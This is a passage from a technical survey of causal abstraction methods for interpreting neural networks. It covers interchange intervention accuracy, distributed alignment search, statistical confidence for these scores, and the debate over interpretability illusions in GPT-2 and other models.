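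*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) traces this condition to Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), who called a pair of models that meets it an exact transformation. The 2017 version covered only interventions that set variables to fixed values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended it to interventions that edit a mechanism while keeping part of what it computes. This extension is needed for neural networks because a meaningful quantity is often encoded as a direction across many neurons, and fixing those neurons would overwrite everything else they encode.

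### Constructive and approximate abstraction

In 2019 Beckers and Halpern defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, which restricts the form of $\tau$. The low-level variables must fall into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group to ignore. A separate function computes each high-level variable's value from the activations in its group. Beckers and Halpern gave examples of exact transformations that don't have this form.

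Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such alignment map amounts to three operations: dropping the ignored variables, merging each group into one variable, and merging values that mean the same thing. One of their examples is a small network that finds the larger of two numbers. Some of its hidden neurons hold the exact difference between the numbers, but the high-level variable records only which number is larger. The abstraction can legitimately discard the size of the difference as long as the algorithm still predicts the network's behaviour under every matching intervention.

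Trained networks rarely meet such an all-or-nothing condition. Approximate abstraction replaces it with a numerical score. Computing the score requires choosing a probability distribution over interventions, a measure of distance between the two resulting states, and a way to summarise the distances. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern used the largest distance, so a single bad intervention gives a bad score. Researchers studying neural networks usually take the average, so a rare failure barely changes the score, however serious it is.

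### The interchange intervention

Setting a group of neurons to arbitrary values can create a state that has no translation. An interchange intervention avoids this by using the values those neurons take on a real input. For a variable $X$ and a group of neurons $G$ aligned with it, the test runs as follows.

1. Choose two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$.
2. Run the high-level model on the source and record the value of $X$. Run it on the base with $X$ set to that value, and record the output.
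3. Patch the activations of $G$ from the network's run on the source into its run on the base, and record the output.
4. Check whether the two outputs match.

Step 2 is what ordinary activation patching lacks: an exact prediction of what the patch should do. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tests in which the prediction is right:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\Big[\,N_{G\leftarrow G(s)}(b) = H_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)\,\Big]$$

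Here $D$ is the set of input pairs, $G(s)$ and $X(s)$ are the values that $G$ and $X$ take on the source, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source are the same input in every pair, the swap changes nothing, and the formula reduces to ordinary accuracy.

When an algorithm has several variables, each can take its value from a different source input, so the number of possible tests grows quickly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand for a task with four objects, each with one of three shapes. The task has 81 inputs, which give 6,561 base-source pairs for each of the algorithm's two intermediate variables and 531,441 combinations when both variables change at once. Nobody can run every combination on a language model, so researchers test a sample. Scoring also varies between studies. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines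 a separate IIA for each high-level variable, while other studies count a pair as a success only if the prediction holds for all the variables, which gives lower scores.

### Choosing pairs that separate two hypotheses

The adding network shows how much the swap test depends on the choice of inputs. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, and a researcher swaps the neurons that may store $S = a + b$. A rival hypothesis is that the same neurons store $T = b + c$.

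| Source | Prediction if the neurons store $a+b$ | Prediction if they store $b+c$ |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 9) | (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 | 1 + (5 + 9) = 15 |
| (4, 5, 6) | (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 | 1 + (5 + 6) = 12 |

An output of 12 with the source (4, 5, 9) supports $S$ and rules out $T$. With the source (4, 5, 6), an output of 12 fits both $S$ and $T$, but it still shows that the neurons affect the output, which would otherwise have stayed at 6.

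The two predictions coincide whenever $a$ and $c$ change by the same amount between base and source. If the network stores $S$ and every number is a random digit from 0 to 9, this happens in 6.7% of pairs, so the wrong hypothesis would score an IIA of 0.067. If every test input had $a = c$, it would score 1.00. If the network output only whether the sum was odd or even, it would score 0.50 on random digits. The same wrong hypothesis about the same neurons can therefore get almost any score, depending on the inputs and on how detailed the output is.

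### Distributed alignment search

Early interchange tests assumed that each high-level variable had its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example where this assumption fails. A network receives two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons are a 20-degree rotation of the inputs:

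$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Suppose we hypothesize that $h_1$ stores the first input, and take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Copying $h_1$ from the source into the base should then have the same effect as setting the first input to 1, which gives "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. Copying the first coordinate from the source gives a sum of 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as predicted. The network stores the first input separately, along a direction that involves both neurons.

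Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It multiplies a layer's activations $h$ by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which changes the coordinates but preserves lengths and angles, and it gives each high-level variable a subspace of the new coordinates. The swap then replaces only those subspaces and rotates the result back:

$$h^* = R^{-1}\Big(P_0 R\,h(b) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_j R\,h(s_j)\Big)$$

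The projection $P_j$ keeps only the part in variable $j$'s subspace, which comes from source $s_j$. The projection $P_0$ keeps the remaining part, which comes from the base. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this remainder as holding activity irrelevant to the behaviour. The paper also allows invertible transformations other than rotations.

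To find $R$, DAS minimises the cross-entropy between the network's output after the swap and the output that the high-level model predicts:

$$\min_R \sum_{b,\,s_1,\dots,s_k} \text{CE}\Big(N_{h\leftarrow h^*}(b),\; H_{X_1\leftarrow X_1(s_1),\dots,X_k\leftarrow X_k(s_k)}(b)\Big)$$

The cross-entropy is large when the network gives the predicted answer a low probability. Gradient descent adjusts only $R$, not the network's weights. The researcher still has to choose the high-level model, the layer and the size of each subspace.

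The main 2023 result came from a three-layer network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With 16 neurons per layer, DAS found a rotation of the first layer that gave this algorithm an IIA of 1.00. The best set of individual neurons found by search scored 0.60, and the set closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used for training, so they are somewhat inflated. In the third layer, the same algorithm scored 0.50, which is chance, and the hypothesis that the first layer stores the identity of the first object scored 0.52.

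### Four hypotheses about Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Its version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to assign to each variable. It gives every rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 for each variable, and gradually pushes the weights to 0 or 1 during training. Each variable the method found typically took up 5–10% of the layer's dimensions.

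The task was to say "yes" if a price fell between two limits, and "no" otherwise. Wu and colleagues wrote four algorithms that solve it perfectly, so their answers differ only under intervention. Suppose the base asks whether $2.00 lies between $3.00 and $8.00, and the source asks whether $3.50 lies between $1.30 and $8.55. One algorithm stores whether the price is above the lower limit, which is true for the source. Copying that value into the base changes the answer from "no" to "yes", because $2.00 is below $8.00. Another stores the midpoint of the limits and says "yes" if the price is within half the gap between the limits of that midpoint. Copying the source's midpoint, $4.925, leaves the answer at "no", because $2.00 is $2.925 away and half the base's gap is only $2.50.

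| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| That, and whether the price is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca itself got 85% of the prices right. The two algorithms that check the limits one at a time clearly did better than the others, and they are compatible because one is a coarser version of the other. The alignment also carried over to new limits. A rotation trained only on "between 5.49 and 8.49" scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on "between 2.51 and 5.51", which suggests it captured the result of the comparison rather than particular prices.

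### What a score of 0.85 means

An IIA of 0.85 means that the network gave the predicted answer after 85% of the swaps tested. It doesn't mean that the hypothesis accounts for 85% of the computation, or that it has an 85% chance of being right.

The strength of a 0.85 score depends on what a worthless alignment would score. If a random rotation scores 0.50, then 0.85 covers 70% of the distance from there to a perfect score, but only 63% if the random rotation scores 0.60. On a task with thousands of possible answers, the baseline could be close to zero, which would make 0.85 much stronger evidence.

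The network's own mistakes also lower the score, because the high-level model usually gives the correct answer and the network sometimes doesn't. Wu and colleagues therefore regard a score near Alpaca's 85% accuracy as about the highest one could expect. This is only partly convincing, because when they tested only cases that Alpaca got right, the IIA of the algorithm that checks both limits rose only from 0.86 to 0.88. Mistakes therefore explain few of the failures, and the rest must come from the hypothesis, the alignment or the swap itself.

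A description can be misleading even when its score is perfect. Geiger, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with a variable for whether the first word entails the second had an IIA of 1.00. The researchers then trained a second rotation inside that variable's subspace and found that the subspace split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so the subspace can get a perfect score as a store of the relation even if the network hasn't computed the relation yet. The same check scored 0.51 in the network that compares pairs of objects, so that network does seem to store whether the pair matches rather than the objects themselves.

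Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that alignment with an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for a network to implement that algorithm. A flexible enough alignment map can fit almost any algorithm, and a swap can work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

### Where a hypothesis holds and where it fails

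An average of 0.85 could come from failures scattered at random or from a hypothesis that works perfectly on some inputs and fails on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly and test every pair in both directions, with each input serving once as base and once as source. They connect two inputs in a graph if the high-level model predicts both outputs correctly for every variable.

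A set of inputs in which every pair has a connection is a region where the hypothesis works without exception. Finding the largest such set is computationally hard, so Li and colleagues use a greedy search and accept any set in which at least 98% of the pairs have a connection. They then train a classifier to predict which region a new input belongs to. This step matters because the search selects inputs for their agreement, so high agreement among them is expected.

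They first tried the method on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate the formula ($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$, where each $o$ is a comparison between two tokens. DAS found a place in layer 7 that seemed to store the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The graph split into two regions according to whether "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was true. Pairs within a region mostly agreed with the hypothesis, while pairs across regions mostly did not agree with it.

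The explanation is that this place stores $o_3$, not the final answer. When "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false, $o_3$ is the final answer, so mistaking one for the other makes no difference. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, a place that stores exactly $o_3$ should get an IIA of 0.81 under the hypothesis that it stores the answer, close to the 0.78 observed. A hypothesis that names the wrong variable can therefore score in this range. Li and colleagues added "$o_1$ and $o_2$" to the algorithm as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and arrived at the full formula. They conclude that the model doesn't use the equivalent formula ($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$).

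Their second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model. Each prompt contained ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled the cup?". The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by storing the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs had a connection in the graph. A connection requires the swap to succeed in both directions, so the IIA could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.62. The hypothesis worked mainly for the first three statements and the last, and mostly failed for the six in between. An earlier study of the task had found the same pattern by checking each position separately.

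A classifier that used only the position selected new inputs with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%. A classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many mostly inactive features, selected inputs with an IIA of 98%, so the boundary depends on more than position.

The third test is less informative than it looks. Li and colleagues trained a rotation of Llama-3.1-8B to isolate the language spoken in a city from other facts about it, such as its continent. The IIA on new cities was only 14.3%, but they found regions of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities where it was about 98%. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so a subspace with no effect would also pass. The same problem affects the logic task's region where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is true, since the final answer there is always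 "true". It is much less serious for the Gemma result, where the region includes four positions and most swaps should change the answer. Reporting how many swaps within a region change the predicted answer would make it easy to tell these cases apart.

The method also needs a lot of computation. Testing every pair of the 512 prompts in the Gemma experiment takes about 260,000 swaps, and Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable.

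### Stopping early and searching for failures

An IIA from a sample of swaps is also only an estimate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats it as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, and shows how much the choice of distribution can matter. Its experiment compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each test replaced some of those 256 neurons' values in both networks with their values on another image, then checked whether the networks predicted the same digit. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% of the time when each had a 50% chance. Each figure is correct only for its own swap probability, so reporting it without that probability would be misleading.

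If a researcher fixes the number of tests, $n$, in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of at most $\pm\sqrt{\log(40)/(2n)}$, which is ±0.14 for 100 tests and ±0.014 for 10,000. But researchers often check the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good. Each check is another chance to stop on a score that is high by luck, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold for every sample size at once. The simplest version divides the permitted error probability $\delta$ among all possible stopping points:

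$$|\hat\theta_n - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}} \quad \text{for all } n, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the true average and $\hat\theta_n$ is the estimate after $n$ tests. The $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so the chance that *any* of the intervals misses $\theta$ is at most $\delta$. This guarantee requires a wider interval. After 5,000 tests at 95% confidence, it is ±0.046, compared with ±0.019 for a sample size fixed in advance.

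In a more efficient version, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the method rules out a value once the gambler does this by betting against it. Because the bets adapt to how much the results vary, this version needs far fewer tests when nearly all of them agree. For the simplified digit network at the 10% swap probability, it took 64 tests to establish agreement of at least 90%, while the simpler version took 1,141.

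Asiaee also covers tests that a researcher chooses adaptively, such as by focusing on swaps like those that have already failed. A plain average would then underestimate the IIA. Asiaee corrects for this by multiplying each result by the ratio of the swap's probability under the stated distribution to its probability under the adaptive rule. Mixing in some swaps from the stated distribution keeps these ratios from becoming very large. The intervals remain valid, but the adaptive rules didn't save much work. Showing that agreement was below 70% took a median of 118 tests with the better adaptive rule and 88 with random sampling, over only five runs each.

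The same method applies to ordinary activation patching. Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on corrupted sentences from the IOI task and restored selected heads to their clean activations. Restoring three name-mover heads recovered 96.4% of the lost logit difference on average, and restoring a 13-head circuit recovered 97.2%, each to within about half a percentage point.

Searching for the best alignment requires a further correction. Wu and colleagues reported the highest IIA across many layers and token positions, and Haklay and colleagues reported the best of fifteen groupings. A simple correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates. For 100 candidates and a fixed sample size, this widens a 95% Hoeffding interval by about half. Asiaee stresses that none of these corrections can show whether the chosen abstraction captures the causal structure of interest. In the logic task, for example,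 a wrong hypothesis scored 0.81, and a narrow interval around that score would not reveal the error.

### Abstraction in category theory

The various definitions of abstraction differ in what they let a researcher change and in how they match changes between the two models. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, express them in one framework using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes compose. They call each question that someone can put to a model a query, such as "what is the output if this variable has that value?". With $Q_L$ for a query to the network and $Q_H$ for the matching query to the high-level model, an abstraction must satisfy

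$$\tau \circ Q_L = Q_H \circ \tau$$

where $\circ$ means applying the process on the right first. This is the condition from the start of this section, now for any kind of query. In the terms of category theory, the translations $\tau$ form a natural transformation. Abstraction based on interchange interventions becomes one special case, alongside constructive abstraction and the rotated subspaces of DAS.

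Lorenz and Tull distinguish abstractions by the direction in which they match queries. An upward abstraction starts with a specific change to the network, such as writing particular activations into a layer, and finds the high-level change it corresponds to. A downward abstraction starts with a high-level operation, such as "set $S$", and specifies how to carry it out in the network. Researchers usually present causal abstraction as upward, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward version is more fundamental for many common definitions. It also resembles an experiment, in which the researcher starts with a variable and has to decide which activations to overwrite.

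Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction. Constructive abstraction requires the two models to agree on the results of interventions. Mechanism-level abstraction also requires each step of the algorithm to match a specific part of the network. In the adding network, one identifiable part would have to compute $S$ from $a$ and $b$, and another would have to add $c$. It wouldn't be enough for the sum to change correctly when $S$ is swapped, so an IIA based on final outputs doesn't test for mechanism-level abstraction. Lorenz and Tull characterise this relation mathematically and leave open how often it holds in practice.

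## How an alignment can pass the interchange test and still be wrong

Perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can come from the alignment map or an unusual pathway rather than from the algorithm being tested. Even without either problem, several incompatible algorithms can pass the same test.

### Alignment maps that do the computing

Distributed alignment search (DAS) normally uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an example of what a less restricted function can do. The task is again to say whether two pairs of objects both match or both fail to match. Suppose a system stores whether the first pair matches ($D_1$) and the final answer ($D_2$), and then outputs $D_2$. It doesn't store whether the second pair matches, but this can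 be worked out from $D_1$ and $D_2$, which are equal exactly when the second pair matches.

Let $B_2$ be 1 if $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and 0 if they aren't. A researcher can then describe the system's state by $D_1$ and $B_2$ instead of $D_1$ and $D_2$, swap $B_2$, and translate back. If both pairs match in the base input, then $D_1 = D_2 = B_2 = 1$. Copying in $B_2 = 0$ from another input and translating back gives $D_2 = 0$, so the system outputs "false". An algorithm that compares each pair and then combines the two results predicts the same answer, and it also passes every other test of this kind. But the system had already combined the results before the swap, and the map between the two descriptions supplied the missing comparison.

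Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a far more general result. If each layer's map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs always produce different activations.
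3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron and leave a spare one in each layer.
5. The network solves the task without errors.

Most of these conditions are mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the second, if one ignores rounding.

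The proof is easiest to follow with one variable, $V$, in one layer. Because no two inputs share the same activations, a map can identify the input and rewrite its activations as two parts: the value of $V$ and a label for the input. A swap then combines the base's label with the source's value of $V$. If the two inputs have the same value, the swap changes nothing, and the network answers correctly by the fifth assumption. If the values differ, the swap creates a combination that no ordinary input produces, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation vector, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The full proof repeats this layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to carry information about earlier variables.

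Such a map already contains the right answer to every swap. The network only has to keep its inputs distinguishable and turn an activation vector into an output.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing flexibility. The simplest selected individual neurons, the next were linear (essentially the rotations of ordinary DAS), and the most flexible were neural networks built to be exactly invertible.

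On the task of comparing two pairs, the linear maps reproduced the original DAS result, with a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first. A flexible map achieved nearly perfect IIA in all three layers, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network stores the comparisons. The most flexible map still scored over 80% in untrained networks with random weights.

One algorithm, in which the network stores the identity of the first object, scored near 50% whatever map was used. Further experiments suggested that the layer does encode this identity but that the map was too small to use it. So a low score from a flexible map isn't good evidence against an algorithm either.

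Sutter and colleagues also tested indirect object identification (IOI), using four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one variable: whether the person giving something is the first or the second one named. With a flexible map in the middle layer, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100% in untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they can't do the task. A likely explanation for the perfect score is that a swap copies a continuous activation, which differs between any two sentences even when the variable has the same value in both. This could let the map insert the right name every time.

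The two smallest models never learned the task, and their scores were lower after training than before it, so the score wasn't tracking the models' ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the models' activations may become harder for the map to read late in training.

How flexible a map had to be to score well was more informative. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that score only as training advanced. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to find and change, which the eight-layer map's constant score does not show.

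### What each remedy assumes

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the construction in the proof, but it assumes that networks store variables in linear subspaces. A linear map will miss a variable stored in any other form, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found such variables. They also found that the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

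Another option is to allow more flexible maps but penalise complexity. This requires deciding how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do that. Researchers had the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. They proposed several ways to separate what the network encodes from what the probe learns, but didn't settle on one.

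A researcher could also train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network and report how much better the trained network does. This comparison assumes that the untrained score measures only the map's ability. It is useful for weak maps, but if the untrained network scores 100%, no trained network can do better.

The most convincing remedy is to test the map on sufficiently different inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the IOI map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. They describe the theorem as a form of extreme overfitting, since it guarantees nothing about inputs the map wasn't built for. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue in the 2025 paper that the choice of permissible maps is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. They connect this choice to an old problem in philosophy, that almost any object implements almost any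 computation if any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable.

Testing on new inputs exposes a faulty map only if those inputs differ from the old ones in the right way. The flexible IOI map worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set would have missed the problem. A map can also generalise well even though its swaps affect the output by the wrong route.

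### A swap that activates a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen even when a researcher patches a single direction. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The first neuron holds $x$, but the output ignores it. The second could change the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the number through. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher replaces the base's component in that direction with the source's:

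$$h^* = h(b) + \big(v^\top h(s) - v^\top h(b)\big)\,v$$

With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The direction halfway between the first two neurons is $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The two vectors differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0).

| Direction patched | Hidden vector after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
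| $h_2$ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| $h_3$ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the mixed direction gives exactly the output we would expect if that direction stored $x$. But the patch works by using variation in $h_1$, which does not affect the output, to push $h_2$ to a value it never normally takes. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ causally disconnected and $h_2$ dormant. The fourth row shows that the two mixed directions have opposite effects, +4 and −4, which cancel in normal operation because both directions always change together.

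They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which send the position signal, and the name movers, which use it, but the original analysis found no significant contribution from this MLP. It also has many disconnected directions, because a matrix compresses its 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, leaving at least 2,304 dimensions that have no effect on anything later.

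Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the position signal in this MLP, and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. Like Wang and colleagues, they patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names. Their main score is the share of the logit difference that the patch removes. A score above 100% means that the wrong name gets the higher logit on average.

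| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, while patching one direction within it removed almost half the logit difference. Removing the part of the direction that nothing reads eliminated most of that effect. By contrast, the residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect in the corresponding test. It was also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names (cosine similarity of 0.78, versus about 0.03 for random directions), and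 the S-inhibition heads write to it.

The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect can't depend on anything the MLP learned. They expect such directions in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and they find it implausible that all those MLPs take part in the task.

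They found the same pattern with facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching one MLP direction between "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" could change "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation changed almost nothing. They also showed that patching a direction in layers 20 to 35 is close to a known method of editing facts by slightly changing an MLP's weights. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them. An edit can create a new pathway wherever it is made, so a successful edit shouldn't be taken as evidence of where the fact was stored.

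### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) first object to the test for an illusion, which removes a direction's disconnected part and patches along the remainder. They apply the test to $h_3$, the neuron that carries the number in the toy network. The output is 1.8 instead of 5, so this genuine direction would also count as an illusion.

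That figure comes from a calculation that doesn't rescale the remainder of $h_3$, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than 1. With the remainder rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes. Rescaling therefore weakens Wu and colleagues' objection, although they write that it would make it stronger. The test still doesn't work in the toy network, because the illusory direction passes too. The network has a single output, so the remainder of every direction lies along (0, 2, 1). The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

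Their broader point is that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction will often include some disconnected variation. This seems right, and it means that a disconnected part alone can't make a direction illusory. Whether a direction is illusory depends on how much of its effect relies on that part, and the two directions in GPT-2 differ greatly in this respect.

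The second objection is that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA this low as a failure to find anything; the Alpaca study reached about 85%. They add that the logit measure can mislead. If the probability of the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference would shrink by about half without changing the model's behaviour. But removing 46.7% of GPT-2's usual logit difference cuts the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1, a substantial change even if the top prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues note that three such components together would flip the prediction.

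The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to fit a dummy algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and that it probably wouldn't work for other facts. So the experiment shows that misleading directions are easy to find under a lax procedure, but not that they would survive a careful one.

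The two groups hardly disagree about the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and got an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues also recommend using DAS in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch. Geiger co-authored both the reply and the 2024 version of the original paper.

Researchers still disagree about whether a direction that works through a normally inactive pathway reveals something about the network or is an artefact of the patch. Wu and colleagues would consider well-supported cases interesting evidence of hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might really contain two position signals that cancel, and that they have no general definition of the true explanation. They also concede that the distinction in the toy network depends on the choice of coordinates, since rotating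 the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction look like the faithful one. Their argument about GPT-2 relies on treating heads and MLPs as meaningful units.

The distinction may not matter to someone who wants to control a model's output, but it matters a great deal for the claim that GPT-2 uses this MLP to pass on the names' positions. The evidence is against that claim. Near-perfect cancellation is possible, but the random-weight result means we don't need to assume it.

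### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the MLP result, patching a learned part of an activation changed the output more than patching the whole activation did, which turns out to be common. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied why in *Whose Effect Is It?* and proved that when an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. In the toy network the sum is exact: 4 − 4 + 4 = 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In GPT-2's MLP, patching the whole activation gives −8% and patching the learned direction gives 46.7%, so the rest would have to contribute about −55%.

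DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has the same effect as replacing the whole input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, copying only a learned direction for the sentiment of a film review had three times that effect. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead of maximising the effect, the excess mostly disappeared across fourteen models.

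Earlier in the network, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than the whole-state patch at most of the places tested, including some where the whole-state patch had no significant effect. A large effect from a learned alignment is therefore weak evidence that a place in the network carries a variable. IIA can hide this problem because once the whole-state patch produces the predicted answer, a larger effect doesn't change the score.

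This also complicates the residual stream result. The direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful removed 140.7% of the logit difference, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. Given the other evidence, the direction probably carries the position signal, but part of its measured strength seems to come from the training objective. Reporting the whole-state effect next to every learned effect would reveal such cases without extra training.

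A related problem can arise without a dormant direction. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no connection to anything later, so the model behaves exactly as before. An alignment map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb's number, so that swapping "man" for "woman" changes "is" to "are". The interchange test would then support a rule of grammar that the model doesn't follow.

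Here the direction that changes the output is in regular use, and the map connects it to an unrelated concept. The same error can occur in real models without the extra neuron, since they often have directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task. The 2026 study reports that DAS found such parasite features on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. So restricting the map to linear functions isn't enough to prevent the error. Testing on new sentences might not expose it either, if the gender direction works for unfamiliar nouns. A useful control would be to search for a rule known to be false, such as this one, with the same kind of map and the same amount of training. If the false rule scores about as well as the real hypothesis, the real hypothesis has little support.

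### Counting the explanations of a small network

Even without a flexible map or a misleading training objective, many explanations can meet the standard criteria at once. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

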